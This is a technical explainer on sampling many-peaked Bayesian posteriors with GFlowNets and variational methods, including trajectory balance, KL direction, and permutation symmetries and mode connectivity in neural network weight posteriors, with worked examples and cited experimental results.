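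Written reasoning can also serve as the latent variable. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that penalizing KL(q||prior) does not make q cover all the reasoning that is probable under the prior. A model trained this way could lose whole lines of argument, even though its latent variable is far from collapsed.

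## GFlowNets on many-peaked targets

Some hypotheses are made of many small parts, such as written arguments, causal graphs (arrows between variables) and evolutionary trees (branches joined in pairs). The number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to list, and the posterior over them often has many separate peaks. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) samples such objects by building them one step at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior. In practice, the number of peaks it finds depends largely on where its training examples come from.

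### Building a hypothesis step by step

Suppose a machine has stopped, and the cause could be a blocked pump, a stuck valve, both or neither. The prior times the likelihood is 0.001 for neither fault, 0.003 for the pump alone, 0.004 for the valve alone and 0.002 for both. Dividing each by their sum, 0.01, gives posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

A GFlowNet for this problem starts with an empty list of faults and at each step either adds a fault or stops. Each list is a state, and the route from the empty list to a finished hypothesis is a trajectory. The forward policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The forward policy below samples the posterior exactly.

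| Faults on the list | Stop | Add pump | Add valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pump | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| Valve | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Pump and valve | 1 | – | – |

Two trajectories lead to "both", because either fault can come first. Their probabilities add up to 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is the correct probability for "both".

If the sampler made each trajectory's probability proportional to the score at its end, the score of 2 would count twice and "both" would have a probability of 4/12, or 0.33. A GFlowNet avoids this with a backward policy, which starts from a finished object and gives the probability of each previous state. Here it gives each of the two orders a probability of 1/2, so each trajectory to "both" gets half of the score.

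### Trajectory balance

Realistic problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network outputs the forward policy. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed training it with the loss

L(τ) = ( log [ Ẑ P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ|x)) ] )².

Here τ is a trajectory, x is the object at its end and R(x) is the score. P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, and P_B(τ|x) is the product of the backward ones. Ẑ is a trainable number that estimates Z, the sum of all the scores. For the trajectory that adds the pump and then the valve, the numerator is 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1 and the denominator is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the loss is zero.

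If the loss is zero for every trajectory, then Ẑ P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ|x). Summing both sides over all trajectories that end at the same x turns the left-hand side into Ẑ times the probability that the sampler produces x. The right-hand side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of these trajectories sum to 1. Summing over all objects then gives Ẑ = Z, so the sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

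The argument needs zero loss on every trajectory. Training must therefore draw from a distribution that gives all of them some probability.

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared the two sides at a single state or a single step. One of these, detailed balance, appears in the experiments below. Whitammer and colleagues argue that such losses are slow to pass information from the final score back through a long trajectory.

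### The link with reverse KL

Training is on-policy if the trajectories come from the current forward policy, and off-policy otherwise. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proved that on-policy trajectory balance gives the forward policy the same expected gradient as reverse KL, up to a factor of 2.

The proof is short. Write c(τ) for the log ratio inside the square. The gradient of the loss with respect to the forward policy is 2c(τ) ∇log P_F(τ), which the optimizer averages over trajectories from P_F. The gradient of reverse KL is the same average without the 2, and with the true Z in place of Ẑ. Changing Ẑ adds a constant to c(τ). A constant times ∇log P_F(τ) averages to zero under P_F, because the probabilities always sum to 1. So

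E[∇L(τ)] = 2 ∇KL(P_F||P_B),

where P_B stands for the target distribution over trajectories, R(x)P_B(τ|x)/Z. The KL between the finished objects can't be larger than this KL between trajectories.

The result holds even if Ẑ is wrong, but Ẑ still affects how noisy the gradient is. It acts as a baseline, a typical value that the algorithm subtracts from every log ratio to reduce this noise.

On-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL differ only in noise when the backward policy is fixed, but they can behave differently when the algorithm trains both policies. This is because the backward policy's on-policy gradient does not correspond to minimizing any f-divergence, as Fawkes and Hartford (2026) show in *f-Trajectory Balance*.

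The squared loss does not by itself make a GFlowNet cover all modes, because a GFlowNet trained on its own samples follows the gradient of the mode-seeking divergence. Off-policy training still aims for zero loss everywhere but weights the errors differently.

### A 1 per cent hypothesis

Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 per cent and the sampler gives it a probability of one in a million. Assume that only one trajectory leads to it and that Ẑ is correct. The log ratio is log(0.000001/0.01) = −9.21, and its square is about 85.

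In on-policy training, this error has a weight of one in a million, so it adds only 0.00008 to the average loss. If training visits the hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, the error adds 0.85. The slope of the loss with respect to the hypothesis's log-odds grows by the same factor of ten thousand, from −0.00002 on-policy to −0.18 with the extra visits. For forward KL, the slope was −0.01 in the earlier calculation for a dropped hypothesis.

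These are averages, and a real run may not contain the rare trajectory. If the sampler is unchanged, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million on-policy trajectories will never include this hypothesis. If the sampler visits the hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, a run of the same length will include it about ten thousand times.

An analyst could also train with reverse KL on exploratory samples and use importance weights to correct for how they were drawn. But the correct weight for this hypothesis is 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand, which brings its contribution back to 0.00008. Whitammer and colleagues emphasize that importance weights make the gradient noisy, but in this example even noise-free weights would cancel the benefit of visiting the hypothesis more often. Off-policy trajectory balance helps because it doesn't use these weights.

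### Four peaks on a grid

Whitammer and colleagues first tested these ideas on a 128 × 128 grid. The sampler starts in one corner and at each step moves one cell along either axis or stops. The score is high in a block near each corner and 0.001 in between. By their formula, each corner block holds about 25 per cent of the probability and the region between them only 0.4 per cent. To reach another block, the sampler has to take at least 96 steps without stopping. If it chose each of the three actions with equal probability, its chance of taking that many steps would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

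The experiment compared trajectory balance with four variational methods. Two of these train the sampler with forward KL and two with reverse KL. The methods in each pair differ in how they train the backward policy. The off-policy versions made stopping less likely, by an amount that shrank to zero during training. Of these versions, only the variational ones used importance weights. Each method had five runs of a million trajectories.

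The measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric, so it favours neither direction of KL. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

The forward-KL methods found all four peaks fastest, but fitted them unevenly where the target is flat. The reverse-KL methods could reach a low loss without finding every peak. Trajectory balance found all four, fitted them precisely and reached the lowest JSD. Exploration improved every method, and trajectory balance the most.

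On two easier grids, where the score between the peaks was 0.1 instead of 0.001, the reverse-KL methods matched trajectory balance and beat the forward-KL ones, without any exploration. The higher score puts about 25 per cent of the total probability between the peaks on the 64 × 64 grid, so a sampler is rewarded for visiting that region and can find the other corners on the way. As with the Gaussian fits, whether reverse KL drops a peak depends on how low the probability is between the peaks.

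Whitammer and colleagues attribute the uneven texture to the mean-seeking behaviour of forward KL. That is at most part of the explanation, since both directions of KL have the same minimum if the network can represent the target. Another possible cause is noise in the gradients. In *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita (2024) argue that the importance weights and baselines in these experiments made the gradients biased and noisy, and that this may have made the comparison unfair to the variational methods.

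The experimenters chose the learning rates and other settings for all the methods by measuring the JSD to the exact target, an advantage that a user with an unknown posterior would not have. Each peak held a quarter of the probability, so the grid does not test whether a method finds a rare hypothesis.

### Molecules

The second task was to build molecules from a library of fragments. The score was a neural network's estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a particular protein, raised to a power β. A higher β makes the target more concentrated. The backward policy was fixed, so on-policy trajectory balance and on-policy reverse KL had the same expected gradient. The off-policy versions sometimes took random actions to explore.

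There are too many molecules to list, so Whitammer and colleagues measured the correlation between the log score and the sampler's log probability on a held-out set. They ran four methods with four values of β and four learning rates, and repeated each setting three times.

- Off-policy trajectory balance gave the highest correlation and varied least between runs.
- The two on-policy methods were close to each other, though reverse KL was more sensitive to the learning rate.
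- Off-policy reverse KL with importance weights did worse than its on-policy version, especially at low β, where the target is more diverse.
- Off-policy forward KL never exceeded an average correlation of 0.1.

Correlation is a weak test of whether a sampler has the right proportions. A sampler that produced each molecule in proportion to the square of its score would have a correlation of 1. But if the only two candidates had posterior probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, it would produce the second about 0.01 per cent of the time. The test also cannot detect a missing peak unless some of the held-out molecules come from it.

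### Posteriors over causal graphs

The third experiment is the most informative for Bayesian inference, because Whitammer and colleagues could compute the whole posterior. Each hypothesis was a directed graph without cycles, whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The sampler started with no arrows and added them one at a time.

The data were 100 observations from a random network with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. For such models the likelihood of a graph, averaged over the strengths of its arrows, has an exact formula. The prior was uniform. Peaks arise naturally in this problem because different graphs can explain the data equally well. With two variables, for example, more observations cannot distinguish an arrow from X to Y from an arrow from Y to X.

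There are 25 possible graphs with three variables, 543 with four and 29,281 with five. The off-policy methods used a replay buffer, which stores earlier graphs for reuse in training. The table gives the JSD to the exact posterior, averaged over 20 data sets.

| Training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
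| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform nearly equally throughout, as the theorem implies for a fixed backward policy. With five variables, replay reduces the error of trajectory balance by a factor of about 500.

These figures can be expressed as the share of the posterior that a sampler misses. Suppose a sampler omits some graphs and has the right proportions for the rest. If the omitted graphs hold 60 per cent of the posterior, the JSD is 0.27, which is about the on-policy result with five variables. The actual error may have taken another form, but it was equally large. For off-policy trajectory balance, the JSD of 0.0005 means that the omitted graphs can hold at most 0.16 per cent of the posterior on average.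 Omitting a single graph that holds 1 per cent of the posterior would give a JSD of 0.0035.

The criticism by da Silva and colleagues does not affect the comparison between the two versions of trajectory balance, since neither uses importance weights. But the problem is small enough for training to visit nearly every graph. Each batch contained 256 graphs, so 115 batches could hold all 29,281. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many for any buffer to hold more than a tiny fraction.

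### Ways to reach new peaks

Some exploration methods help a sampler find new peaks, and others help it keep peaks it has found. Replay mainly does the second. An untrained sampler usually samples broadly, so it may visit a hypothesis early on that it would later rarely sample. If the buffer holds 1,000 hypotheses and returns them equally often, the 1 per cent hypothesis from the example makes up a thousandth of the training data and adds 0.085 to the loss, a thousand times more than in on-policy training. Replay adds nothing to the loss for a hypothesis that has never entered the buffer.

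Random actions and flatter action probabilities can reach new objects, but the chance of success falls quickly with the number of steps that have to go right. Local search starts from a promising finished object, undoes its last few steps with the backward policy and rebuilds it with the forward policy. This is efficient if the next peak shares most of its parts with the current one. In the causal-graph problem, a short search may not reach a graph whose first arrow points the other way.

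An adaptive teacher is a second sampler that learns to produce trajectories on which the first sampler has a high loss. This concentrates training where the first sampler is most wrong, including at peaks it has found but given too little probability. Like the first sampler, the teacher learns from sampled trajectories, so it can find a new peak only by chance or when high losses elsewhere lead it there.

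The same difficulty occurs with continuous quantities. A diffusion sampler starts at a fixed point and takes many small random steps, and a network learns which way to drift at each one. In a small experiment, Whitammer and colleagues trained a ten-step sampler on a target whose eight Gaussian peaks form a ring at distance 2 from the starting point. If the drift is close to zero at the start of training, the final positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and only about 1 in 3,000 lies as far out as the ring.

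They added extra noise to the steps to explore, and found this essential for reaching all the peaks. With this noise, trajectory balance gave a better fit than the other methods. Wake-sleep, which trains this sampler by forward KL, reached every peak but placed them off-centre and stretched them. The two methods that trained the backward policy by forward KL failed with numerical errors.

### Changing the divergence

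Another approach replaces reverse KL with a divergence that favours covering all modes. da Silva and colleagues trained GFlowNets directly on reverse KL, forward KL and two alpha-divergences, Rényi's and Tsallis's, both with α = 0.5. They reduced the noise with control variates, quantities with a known average that an algorithm subtracts from its estimates. The table gives the final errors, measured as the total absolute difference from the target probabilities in the first three columns and as the JSD in the last.

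| Objective | Evolutionary trees | Sequences | Sets | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Forward KL | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Rényi | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Tsallis | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

No objective was best on every task. Reverse KL did better than trajectory balance on sequences and sets, even though the two have the same expected gradient when training is on-policy and the backward policy is fixed. This supports the view that noise explains part of the earlier results. Forward KL did best on the Gaussian mixture, which has several peaks, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs and the reported spread was 0.10. The Rényi and Tsallis divergences depend on the same integral, so they have the same best fit and can differ only in how training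 reaches it.

The printed formula for the forward-KL gradient weights each trajectory by the sampler's probability divided by the target's, but the weight should be the target's probability divided by the sampler's. Anyone implementing the method should therefore rederive the gradient.

Fawkes and Hartford keep the form of trajectory balance but change the penalty on its log ratio, Δ, which is negative when the sampler's probability is too low. For any f-divergence, they construct a penalty whose on-policy gradient matches that of the divergence. Off-policy, the penalty still has its minimum at the correct distribution, provided that training samples can include everything to which the target gives positive probability. The penalty Δ²/2 corresponds to reverse KL, and Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 to forward KL.

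The following table applies five of these penalties to the 1 per cent hypothesis, where Δ = −9.21.

| Divergence | Penalty when visited | Average contribution, on-policy | Average contribution, visited 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | 8.2 | 0.000008 | 0.08 |
| Reverse KL (trajectory balance) | 42 | 0.00004 | 0.42 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.75 | 107 | 0.0001 | 1.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 378 | 0.0004 | 3.8 |
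| Forward KL | 9,990 | 0.01 | 100 |

In their notation, α = 0 corresponds to forward KL and α = 1 to reverse KL, the opposite of the convention in the earlier table of alpha-divergences.

Changing the penalty from reverse to forward KL raises the on-policy contribution more than 200-fold. But that contribution comes entirely from a type of draw that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and a penalty of nearly 10,000. The run of a million trajectories still has a 37 per cent chance of never producing such a draw. If one occurs, it may disrupt the rest of training.

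In the experiments, the penalties had the effects expected from their divergences. On the grid, samplers trained with forward KL and Hellinger found the four peaks sooner than one trained with ordinary trajectory balance, while the sampler trained with Pearson stayed at the first peak it found. For a GFlowNet that designs molecules from feasible chemical reactions, stable training required values of α much closer to 1. Setting α to 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while 1.2 made the sampler collapse. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the most diverse set of high-scoring molecules.

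Fawkes and Hartford also adapted a diffusion model of handwritten digits to produce only even digits. Trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s, while the penalties for other divergences gave a more balanced mix. The original model could already generate every digit, so all the peaks were reachable from the start.

### What a small loss guarantees

A user who cannot compute the posterior sees only the training loss. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, show how much a small loss implies about the sampler. For trajectory balance, their bound is

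KL(q||p) + KL(p||q) ≤ D √(2KL̄),

where q is the sampler's distribution over finished objects and p is the target.

- L̄ is half the average squared log ratio over the training trajectories.
- D is the sum, over all trajectories, of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the target's. It is never more than 2.
- K is the coverage ratio. For each trajectory, divide its share of D by its probability in training. K is the largest result.

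K is therefore small when training often visits the trajectories on which the sampler and the target disagree. In the running example, the sampler gives a probability of one in a million to a hypothesis whose target probability is 1 per cent, and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. D is then 0.02, and half of it comes from that hypothesis. We also assume that Ẑ has adjusted so that the other hypotheses have no loss.

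| How often training visits the hypothesis | Loss L̄ | Coverage ratio K | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (on-policy) | 0.00004 | 500,000 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.43 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Never | 0 | infinite | none |

The true value of the left-hand side is 0.09 in every row, so the bound is fairly tight where it applies. The loss ranges from 0.43 to zero for the same sampler. A user who sees a loss of 0.00004 can conclude little without knowing K, and computing K requires the target probabilities that the user is trying to find.

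If training never visits the hypothesis, the only sign of the omission is that Ẑ is 1 per cent too low, which nobody can detect because the true Z is unknown.

For an undiscovered peak, K is finite only if training already gives some probability to the trajectories that lead there. Random exploration meets this condition, but K can still be enormous. Suppose a hypothesis results from 40 yes-or-no choices and training makes every choice at random. Each trajectory then has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the sampler has lost a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the posterior probability, K is about 5 × 10¹¹. To guarantee a total divergence below 0.1, the average loss would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. No feasible number of samples could confirm that, because they would almost certainly not include the missing hypothesis. Reducing K to 50 would require training to visit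 the hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, which someone could arrange only by knowing where it is.

Hu and colleagues also study when training reaches a small loss. They divide the error on the training trajectories into a part that a small change in the network's parameters could reduce and a remainder that no such change would affect. Only the first part contributes to the gradient. If a table stores every probability separately, the remainder is zero. Under further conditions, including good coverage, the average loss after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T until it reaches the level set by the remainder.

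A limited network and poor coverage therefore appear as separate terms. The convergence result for the sampler assumes that K stays below a fixed limit throughout training. On-policy training breaks this assumption when it loses a peak, because the rate of training visits to the peak falls towards zero along with the sampler's probability for it, and K grows without limit. Hu and colleagues suggest replay, flatter action probabilities and a fixed share of exploration to keep the training distribution from changing too quickly. They leave open whether neural networks meet their coverage conditions in practice.

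## Neural network weights with interchangeable solutions

In a neural network, many peaks of the posterior over the weights represent the same function. An approximate posterior q that keeps only one of these peaks still includes that function and can still make the right predictions.

In a network with one hidden layer of 10 units, each unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping all the weights of two units leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the next layer adds up the same ten contributions in a different order. This is called a permutation symmetry. Ten different units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so each solution has that many copies in weight space. The usual Gaussian prior is the same for every unit, so the copies also have equal posterior density.

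Suppose that the posterior consists only of these copies, that they are well separated, and that q fits one perfectly and omits the rest. The earlier rule for a dropped peak gives a reverse KL of −log(1/3,628,800), or 15.1 nats, yet q's predictions are identical to the posterior's. Dropping a distinct hypothesis that has 1 per cent of the posterior probability gives a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats. But if that hypothesis is the only one under which a certain valve fails, the predicted probability of failure falls from 1 per cent to zero.

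KL divergence over weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the approximation harms predictions. If an analyst compared distributions over functions instead, the divergence for the omitted copies would fall from 15.1 nats to zero, while the divergence for the omitted hypothesis would still be 0.01 nats.

### Label switching in mixture models

Statisticians already knew this problem from mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups. Suppose some measurements cluster around 0 and others around 10. A two-component model can assign component 1 to the lower cluster and component 2 to the upper one, or the reverse, and the likelihood is the same either way. With K components there are K! labellings. Label switching occurs when an MCMC chain moves from one labelling to another.

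*Predicting exoplanet mass from radius and incident flux* (2021) explains that switching does not harm predictions, because the order of the components does not affect the integrals involved. But it makes summaries of individual components useless. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) notes that all components have the same marginal posterior. In the example, the posterior mean of component 1's centre is 5, where there are no data.

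In this example, a chain that never switches between labellings has missed half of the posterior, though its predictions may be fine. A chain could also switch between labellings and still miss a distinct solution, so *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) goes too far in treating switching as proof of adequate mixing. A lack of switching is still a useful warning, because whatever stops the chain from reaching another labelling may also stop it from reaching a different solution.

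A common remedy is an ordering constraint, such as requiring component 1 to have the lower centre. Another is to relabel the draws after sampling so that their labels agree. Both remove duplicate solutions but keep the distinct ones. Zhu and Fan (2014), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, report that many relabelling algorithms are too slow for large problems.

### Fits that land between copies

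A single Gaussian fitted to a network's weights by forward KL has the same defect as the average component centre. Its mean equals the posterior mean, which by symmetry is the same for every hidden unit. A network with these mean weights therefore has ten identical hidden units and can represent only the functions that a network with one hidden unit can.

Reverse KL would avoid this if it always settled on one copy. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues tested whether it does in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024). They fitted a Gaussian, q, to an equal mixture of two round Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. They started q exactly on one peak to encourage mode-seeking, then minimized reverse KL by gradient descent with 5,000 draws per step.

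When the peaks were less than about 5 units apart, the approximation q moved to the midpoint between them. At larger separations, it stayed on one peak. The threshold was proportional to the peaks' standard deviation, at about 1.25 units for a standard deviation of 0.25 and about 10 units for a standard deviation of 2.

The threshold also depends on where q starts. Repeating the earlier two-peak calculation shows that the midpoint fit has the lower reverse KL up to a separation of about 5.6. At a separation of 5, its reverse KL is 0.48 nats, against 0.67 for the best fit on one peak. An optimizer that starts on a peak can still stay there, because the one-peak fit remains a local minimum down to a separation of about 4.9.

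Covering both peaks with a fit at the midpoint would have some value if they were distinct hypotheses, but it has none when they are copies of the same solution. The weights between the copies usually compute a worse function. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that interpolating between two trained networks without first matching their units greatly reduces accuracy. The midpoint fit is also too wide, with a standard deviation of 2.4 at a separation of 5, so reverse KL here overstates the uncertainty about the weights.

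Gelberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a network with two trainable weights:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. They trained it on data from the function a|x|, which has two equivalent solutions, (a, −a) and (−a, a). The mean-field fit landed between them, around the point (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input.

### A permutation-invariant posterior

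Their remedy replaces q with an equal mixture of all its permuted copies. For given parameters, the mixture makes the same predictions as q, because permuting the hidden units does not change the function a network computes. Its ELBO is higher by the mutual information between a draw and the copy it came from, which measures how well the draw identifies the copy. With 10 hidden units and no overlap between copies, the increase is 15.1 nats, which exactly cancels the penalty for fitting only one copy.

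The correction can therefore raise the ELBO without changing any prediction, and it can improve predictions only through training. At the midpoint in the two-weight example, swapping the weights leaves q almost unchanged, so the mutual information is close to zero. Training on the new objective favors moving q from the midpoint onto one solution.

In the two-weight network with a = 0.2, the new method reduced the mean squared test error from 0.18 to 0.12. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.19 and 0.16, so this is weak evidence of better predictions. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.33, and the mean-field fit did much better because draws on either side of the midpoint still respond to the input.

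Gelberg and colleagues then trained classifiers on the MNIST digits.

| Hidden units | Mean-field accuracy | Permutation-invariant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% |
| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% |

The gain at 30 units was larger than the variation between runs, but it amounts to about 12 of the 10,000 test images. Its cause is also unclear. A layer of 30 units has about 3 × 10³² permutations, so the method estimates the mixture's entropy from a random sample of them, using 19 per estimate for the figures above. The nearest copy always comes from swapping the two units with the most similar weights. A random permutation has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of being a single swap, so the estimate almost never includes the copies most likely to overlap with q.

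Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby copies more often but leave this to future work. They found that the estimate became noisier in larger models, which currently limits the method to small ones.

They expected the problem to grow with layer width because adding units brings the nearest copy closer, relative to the length of the weight vector. Their proof gives a very loose bound, which for MNIST's 784 inputs and 10 outputs becomes informative only when the layer has more than 10³⁴⁵ units. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion: in a layer of n units, swapping the two with the smallest weights moves the weight vector by at most √(8/n) of its length, or 9 per cent for 1,000 units. But neither bound relates this distance to the width of the peaks, and the mixture experiment showed that the peaks' width determines whether q lands between them.

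### Solutions that make different predictions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that good solutions are not all permuted copies of one network, so permutation symmetry alone does not make missed peaks harmless. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Fort and colleagues defined a mode as a distinct function, so permuted copies counted as one.

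"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared the labels that different trained image classifiers gave to the same test images. Solutions from separate starts disagreed much more than versions saved during a single training run. Classifiers can disagree this way even when their accuracy is similar. For example, two ten-class classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate and make independent errors would disagree on about 19 per cent of images. The real networks disagreed less than independent errors would imply, but their disagreement shows that they were not just permuted copies of one another, since permuted copies always give the same labels.

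Fort and colleagues also drew networks from the neighbourhood of one solution. In one test, they took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, showed them images of house numbers, and measured how much five networks' predictions diverged.

| Source of the five networks | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
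| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations, around one solution | 0.087 |
| Factorized Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Networks drawn from the factorized Gaussian varied less than a tenth as much as networks trained from separate starting points. Fort and colleagues set that Gaussian's widths from the last part of a training run instead of minimizing reverse KL. The experiment therefore supports their explanation of why variational methods do worse, but it doesn't test those methods directly.

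Deep ensembles are useful for finding modes but do not weight them by posterior probability. How often a solution appears depends on how many starting points lead to it. If 1 per cent of starts lead to a solution, five networks have a 5 per cent chance of including it and 50 networks have a 39 per cent chance. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) nevertheless attributes the success of ensembles to their multiple modes, and says that five networks are common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond that. Finding a rare solution may require many more networks.

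### Long Monte Carlo runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared ensembles and variational fits with a reference that required much more computation. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space, on 512 specialized processors. Their three chains on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

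To check the chains, they compared the variance of the pooled draws from all chains with the variance within each chain. A ratio near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all the chains combined. For the predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in 91 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on a set of film reviews, but for some individual weights it was very large. Chains on different permuted copies would produce this pattern, but so would any other difference in weights that has little effect on predictions.

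They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation. Agreement in the table is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, averaged over images.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
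| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Best of four cheaper MCMC methods | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

The ensemble was closer to HMC than the mean-field fit was. Part of this gap could come from the modes the mean-field fit missed or from its errors around the mode it kept. HMC had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, so closeness to the posterior does not guarantee better predictions when test data differ from training data.

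The results also show that distinct functions need not lie on separate peaks. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so the variety within one chain suggests that a single connected region contains many different functions. Similarly, Fort and colleagues traced curved paths between solutions and found that predictions changed along a path while accuracy stayed nearly constant. Counting peaks in weight space can therefore overstate the number of distinct hypotheses, because some peaks are copies of others, or understate it, because one region can contain several functions.

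HMC is also an imperfect reference. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out a large undiscovered region. Three chains could all miss a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the posterior probability and still agree with one another.

### Aligning one network with another

If permutation creates most of the separate peaks, reordering one network's units to match another's should bring the two solutions together. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms for this. In one experiment, they aligned two separately trained image classifiers and found no rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. They argue that networks often have nearly a single basin, or region of low loss, after accounting for permutations, but they also give a counterexample.

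*On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) extends the method to whole distributions. It aligns pairs of variational fits and likewise finds straight paths between them along which the loss does not rise. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) suggests that alignment could make the posterior easier to approximate by reducing the number of modes.

Despite these results, aligned networks may compute different functions. A path of low loss shows only that the networks along it fit the data about equally well. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) finds that networks that agree on every training point can make several distinct sets of predictions elsewhere. It leaves open whether these solutions would share a basin after alignment. If they do, that basin contains functions whose predictions differ meaningfully.

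The single-basin claim is still a conjecture. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists settings in which straight low-loss paths exist, including wide networks with one hidden layer after alignment. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that even after alignment, an interpolated network's activations can vary too little, so some methods rescale them.

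### More symmetries than permutations

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the network has exactly as many units as the true function needs, the posterior approaches an equal mixture of points as data accumulate, with one point for each permutation of the units. The weights remain uncertain even as uncertainty about the function disappears. In this special case, a deep ensemble has a limiting distribution of the same form.

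When a network has more units than it needs, the copies of a solution become connected. Suppose the true function needs a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, which contributes 4 ReLU(x). Two units can make the same contribution if one has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to √3, because 1 × 1 + √3 × √3 = 4. The squared weights sum to 8 in either case, so a Gaussian prior gives both solutions the same density. Any other division of the 4 works too, so the equivalent solutions form a continuous surface.

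Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, examined such posteriors with up to 10 million samples and found them less fragmented when the network had spare units. This limits the scope of the 15-nat calculation, which assumed well-separated copies. It also means Gelberg and colleagues' mixture over permutations accounts for only some of the duplicates in an oversized network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that some transformer components have further symmetries, which include rotations and other invertible transformations as well as permutations.

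The distinction between duplicate and distinct solutions still holds, but an analyst can no longer find the duplicates just by reordering units. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes a method that aligns every network to a common reference. This gives one representative for each set of permuted copies, but it may still leave two networks with different weights and the same function.

### Testing whether two solutions are distinct

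A more direct test is to compare the solutions' predictions on inputs where a wrong answer would change a decision, including rare ones. For each solution, the analyst averages the predictions of several draws around it, then compares these averages across solutions, using the variation among draws around the same solution as a baseline.

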